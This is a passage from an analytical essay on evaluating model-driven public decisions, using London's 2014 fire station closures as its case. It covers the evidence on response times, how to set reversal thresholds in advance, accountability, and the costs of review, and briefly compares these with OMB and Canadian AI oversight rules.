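The Open Data Institute had used the brigade's records to forecast that the average response time would rise by only 3 seconds, from 5 minutes 34 seconds to 5 minutes 37. The London Fire and Emergency Planning Authority later reported that the first engine took 13 seconds longer to arrive in the year to March 2015 than two years before, and the second engine 25 seconds longer. The forecast used a different baseline, so its 3-second rise is not strictly comparable with the 13-second rise. The authority had also taken 13 other engines out of service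 to provide emergency cover, and seven stations were shut for rebuilding at some point in the year. The citywide averages therefore don't show how many of the 13 seconds came from the ten closures.

Taylor (2015), in *Spatial Modelling of Emergency Service Response Times*, looked more closely at the areas affected. He divided London into squares 500 meters wide and used data on fires in homes from 2012 to 2014. For each square and year, he estimated the chance that the first engine would take more than six minutes to reach a fire at 8:30 on a weekday evening. He then picked out squares near the closed stations that met these conditions:

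- The chance of a slow response was probably at least ten percentage points higher in 2014 than in 2012.
- It was probably at least ten points higher in 2014 than in 2013.
- It had probably not risen that much between 2012 and 2013.

The last condition was meant to exclude places where the service was already getting slower. Taylor found worse response times near eight of the ten stations. Bow was less affected, and the area around Clerkenwell showed no clear effect. The squares he identified had about 9 percent of the home fires in the area around the closed stations. In 2014 the median response time in those squares was above six minutes, although the brigade mostly met its target in the wider area.

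This is good evidence that the closures slowed responses in some places, especially because the slow squares were clustered around closed stations. But Taylor chose those squares because their responses had become slower, so their median probably exaggerates the effect. The squares also had only 705 fires in three years. Taylor also could not fully separate the effect of the closures from that of the withdrawn engines.

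Taylor's follow-up in *London's burning* (2016) added data for 2015. In some affected areas, the brigade reached only about half of fires within six minutes. It had also changed which stations covered which streets. Old Kent Road station, for example, mainly sent engines east in 2014 but in every direction in 2015. Results from one year may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

Neither study shows whether anyone was hurt. Taylor wrote that researchers would have to link response times to ambulance and hospital records, and to the cost of property damage. The authority had only casualty totals. Fire deaths fell from 47 in the year to March 2012 to 30 in the year to March 2015. The authority said this confirmed that the changes had not affected safety, but fires and deaths had already been falling for years, and deaths might have fallen further without the closures. Deaths rose in 2015, but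 that is equally weak evidence that the closures killed people.

### Decide in advance what would reverse it

In 2016 Mayer recommended that London keep the closures and monitor the results, so that it could act on any "unacceptable negative impacts." He did not say what would count as unacceptable. If officials wait for the results before setting that limit, they can always choose one that the results don't exceed.

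The city has to be able to tell when the limit has been exceeded. If 5 percent of A's fires are serious, A has 300 serious fires a year, and chance alone will often move that number by 17 or more, so the city couldn't reliably detect 19 extra serious fires in one year, let alone one. Ten districts like A would have 3,000 serious fires a year, with ordinary variation of about 55, so 190 extra would be much easier to detect. Serious fires are therefore a useful measure for a whole program of closures but a poor one for a single firehouse.

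Response times give an earlier warning. Suppose all the delay in A falls on the eighth of its fires that the closed company used to reach first. Fire companies would take an average of 52 seconds longer to reach those 750 fires. If individual trips typically differ from the average by about two minutes, comparing a year of trips with those in a similar area would measure the added delay to within about 17 seconds. The city could promise to reopen the company if trips there lengthened by more than 75 seconds relative to the comparison area, which would be strong evidence that the forecast was too optimistic. A sensible rule would also include a longer-term limit on serious fires across all the districts that lost companies.

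The city must also be able to keep its promise to reverse a closure. By October 2016, London had sold eight of its ten closed stations for a total of £54.6 million. Selling a firehouse saves more money than leaving it empty, but a reviewer should treat a sale before the trial ends as a sign that nobody expects to reverse the closure.

### Name who answers for it

Someone with the power to reopen the company should sign the proposal, including the choice of outcome and the reversal rule. In Canada, before the system starts, the review and the department's response go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. OMB encourages agencies to give responsibility for an AI system's risks to officials who also answer for the results of the program that uses it.

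London's closures pass this test fairly well. The fire authority approved them in September 2013 after the mayor, Boris Johnson, formally directed it to, so voters knew whom to blame, which New Yorkers in the 1970s often did not know.

Another warning sign is an announcement timed so that few people will notice. New York closed a fire station during the 1988 Super Bowl, according to Swersey and colleagues. The timing reduced the immediate protest, but several weeks later 6,000 firefighters marched across the Brooklyn Bridge.

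### The cost of review, and emergencies

The reviewer's fee is usually small. Mayer's review cost London up to £7,500 for 15 days' work, while the plan that closed the stations saved £29.5 million. New Haven paid $3,000 for data analysis and computing, and the consultants worked almost for free. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review, and the country's most sensitive systems need at least two independent reports.

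The delay costs more. Holding up the closure of Engine 9 for three months would have cost New Haven about $190,000 in savings. At Flood's price per company, the same delay to New York's eight closures of December 1974 would have cost $1.2 million. A city loses that money once, while a bad closure can do harm for decades. But if the money has to come from somewhere else, the delay may also hurt people, and a reviewer should count that harm too.

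A city in an emergency may not have time for a full review, though that is a weaker excuse if officials could see the emergency coming months earlier. The city can still rerun the list under another objective and map who would lose, which should take days if the data are ready. It should then make the cuts that are easiest to undo and give each one an expiry date, so that a closure ends unless a full review supports it. OMB has a similar arrangement for AI. An agency can waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct critical operations, but its chief AI officer has to give written reasons, confirm every year that the waiver is still justified, and publish a summary.

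Critics of such reviews can fairly object that delay helps whoever has the most political influence. In Trenton, New Jersey, RAND's methods produced a plan with fewer fire companies and better protection, but the mayor dropped it under pressure in an election year. New Haven had abandoned an earlier plan to close Truck 5, its least busy ladder company, after residents and politicians protested. These protesters had good reason to object, because the siting model later showed that closing Truck 5 would add about two minutes to the nearest ladder company's travel time in the surrounding area.

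A reviewer should compare the model's list with the one the city would probably adopt without the model, and put both through the same steps. If the alternative is a list drawn up by the most influential politicians, even a flawed model may do less harm.
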